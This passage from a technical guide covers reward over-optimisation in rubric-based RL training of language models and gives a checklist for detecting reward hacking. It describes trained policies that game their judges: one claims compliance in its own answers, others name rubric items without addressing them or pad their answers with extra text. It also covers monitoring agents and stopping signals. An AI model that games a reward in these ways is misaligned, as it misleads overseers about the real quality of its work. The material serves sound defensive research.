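In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, on HealthBench and in the comparisons. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics lasted much longer before they also declined from over-optimisation. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which may inflate the win rates, but the best health policy also scored higher on HealthBench, at 0.351 against 0.300.

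A developer can look for the same weakness before training by using best-of-N selection. The developer samples $N$ answers from the starting policy, uses the reward to pick one, and measures its quality with a separate test. If quality stops rising or falls as $N$ grows, the reward is selecting for something other than quality. Liu and Wang compared evaluators with an oracle that picks an answer that passes the benchmark's own check whenever at least one of the answers does. With 16 answers on IFEval, ReVeR achieved 67% of the oracle's improvement over a single answer, compared with 41% for the best of the other evaluators.

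A good best-of-N result is reassuring but limited, because best-of-N can only select from what the starting policy already writes. Only one of that policy's 541 IFEval answers claimed compliance. At that rate, about 3% of prompts would have such an answer among 16 samples, so best-of-N could easily miss the trick that Rubric-ARM's GRPO policy learned.

### Why preference accuracy doesn't predict the policy

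There is only weak evidence for choosing an evaluator by how accurately it picks the preferred answer in a benchmark of pairs, though developers often do this. As described earlier, Skywork picked preferred answers more accurately than RLCF's checklists, but the policy trained with it followed precise instructions less well.

Liu and Wang tested each evaluator on pairs of IFEval answers and then tested the policies on IFEval itself, so their results allow a closer comparison.

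| Evaluator | Accuracy on IFEval pairs | Policy's IFEval average, DPO | Policy's IFEval average, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 67.0 | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 70.8 | 80.3 | 73.8 |
| ReVeR (SFT) | 81.4 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| ReVeR (G-RL) | 83.3 | 82.3 | 80.9 |

Under DPO, a more accurate evaluator always produced a better policy. Under GRPO, this no longer held, and Rubric-ARM's policy fell below its starting score of 77.0. Four evaluators are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because DPO, much like the benchmark, uses an evaluator to rank answers from a fixed set. Even for DPO, the test pairs need to resemble the task for accuracy to predict policy quality. Across all eleven of Liu and Wang's preference tests, ReVeR (G-RL) was one point more accurate than ReVeR (SFT), but its DPO policy had a slightly lower average on the four policy benchmarks.

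Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. A judge that errs at random on 10% of pairs mostly adds noise, while one that errs on 2% because it accepts answers' claims of compliance gives the policy something to exploit. The answers also change during training. On medical answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger models on 82.9% of criteria, but this was a poor guide to how often those models would later reject the criteria it newly credited. Average accuracy doesn't show where the mistakes fall, either. In *Chasing the Tail*, adding more varied models made the rubrics slightly less accurate on strong answers but improved both policies.

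### A procedure for checking a run

No single test catches all these failures, but a developer can combine several without grading every training answer twice:

1. *Try to fool the reward before training.* Take some ordinary answers, edit them, and see how the score changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. For the email, remove the discount in one copy and add "This email meets every requirement" to another.
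2. *Hold back some criteria and prompts.* Someone other than the rubric generator should write the held-out criteria, and they should cover mistakes as well as contents. "Promises nothing beyond the 10% discount" is a good one for the email. These criteria must never enter the reward.
3. *Use a different judge.* Choose a stronger model from another family and have it grade answers to a few hundred fixed prompts every 20 to 25 steps. It should judge them once with the rubric and once without. Disagreement with the training judge about particular criteria suggests judging errors. If the new judge prefers the trained policy only when it has the rubric, the rubric probably omits something.
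4. *Run a benchmark that a program checks.* On IFEval, record both strict and loose accuracy, since a widening gap suggests that the policy is adding text around its answers.
5. *Track length and style.* Count words, headings and closing self-assessments, and compare ordinary scores with versions that control for length or style.
6. *Read samples.* Compare early and late answers to the same prompts, and include the highest-scoring answers and those on which the judges disagree most.
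7. *Stop when the scores part.* If the training reward keeps rising while held-out quality levels off or falls over several checks, go back to the best earlier checkpoint and test it on fresh prompts.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from different points in a training run, proposes a shortcut that the policy may be using, and searches for the step where it began. Over six runs with known biases, its estimates of that step were off by 20 on average. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed three of the six biases. The agent has not been tested on runs with several biases at once, which would be closer to ordinary training.

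Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers $y$, and measure how likely the same policy is to write those answers without the rubric $C$:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

$\Delta$ is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' score, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. But $\Delta$ can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover. With the stronger judge, it kept improving to the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one.

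Stopping early doesn't work for every run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a repeat of its medical training in which appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. If the best checkpoint is the starting model, the developer has to change the rubric, the aggregation or the judge before training again.

Most of this evidence comes from GRPO, but the same procedure works for DPO. The DPO loss does not measure the quality of new answers, even when it is falling, so the developer should save several checkpoints, sample from each one and run the checks on those samples. In iterative DPO, this is best done before building the next round's pairs, because answers that use a trick the judge rewards will become chosen answers in those pairs.
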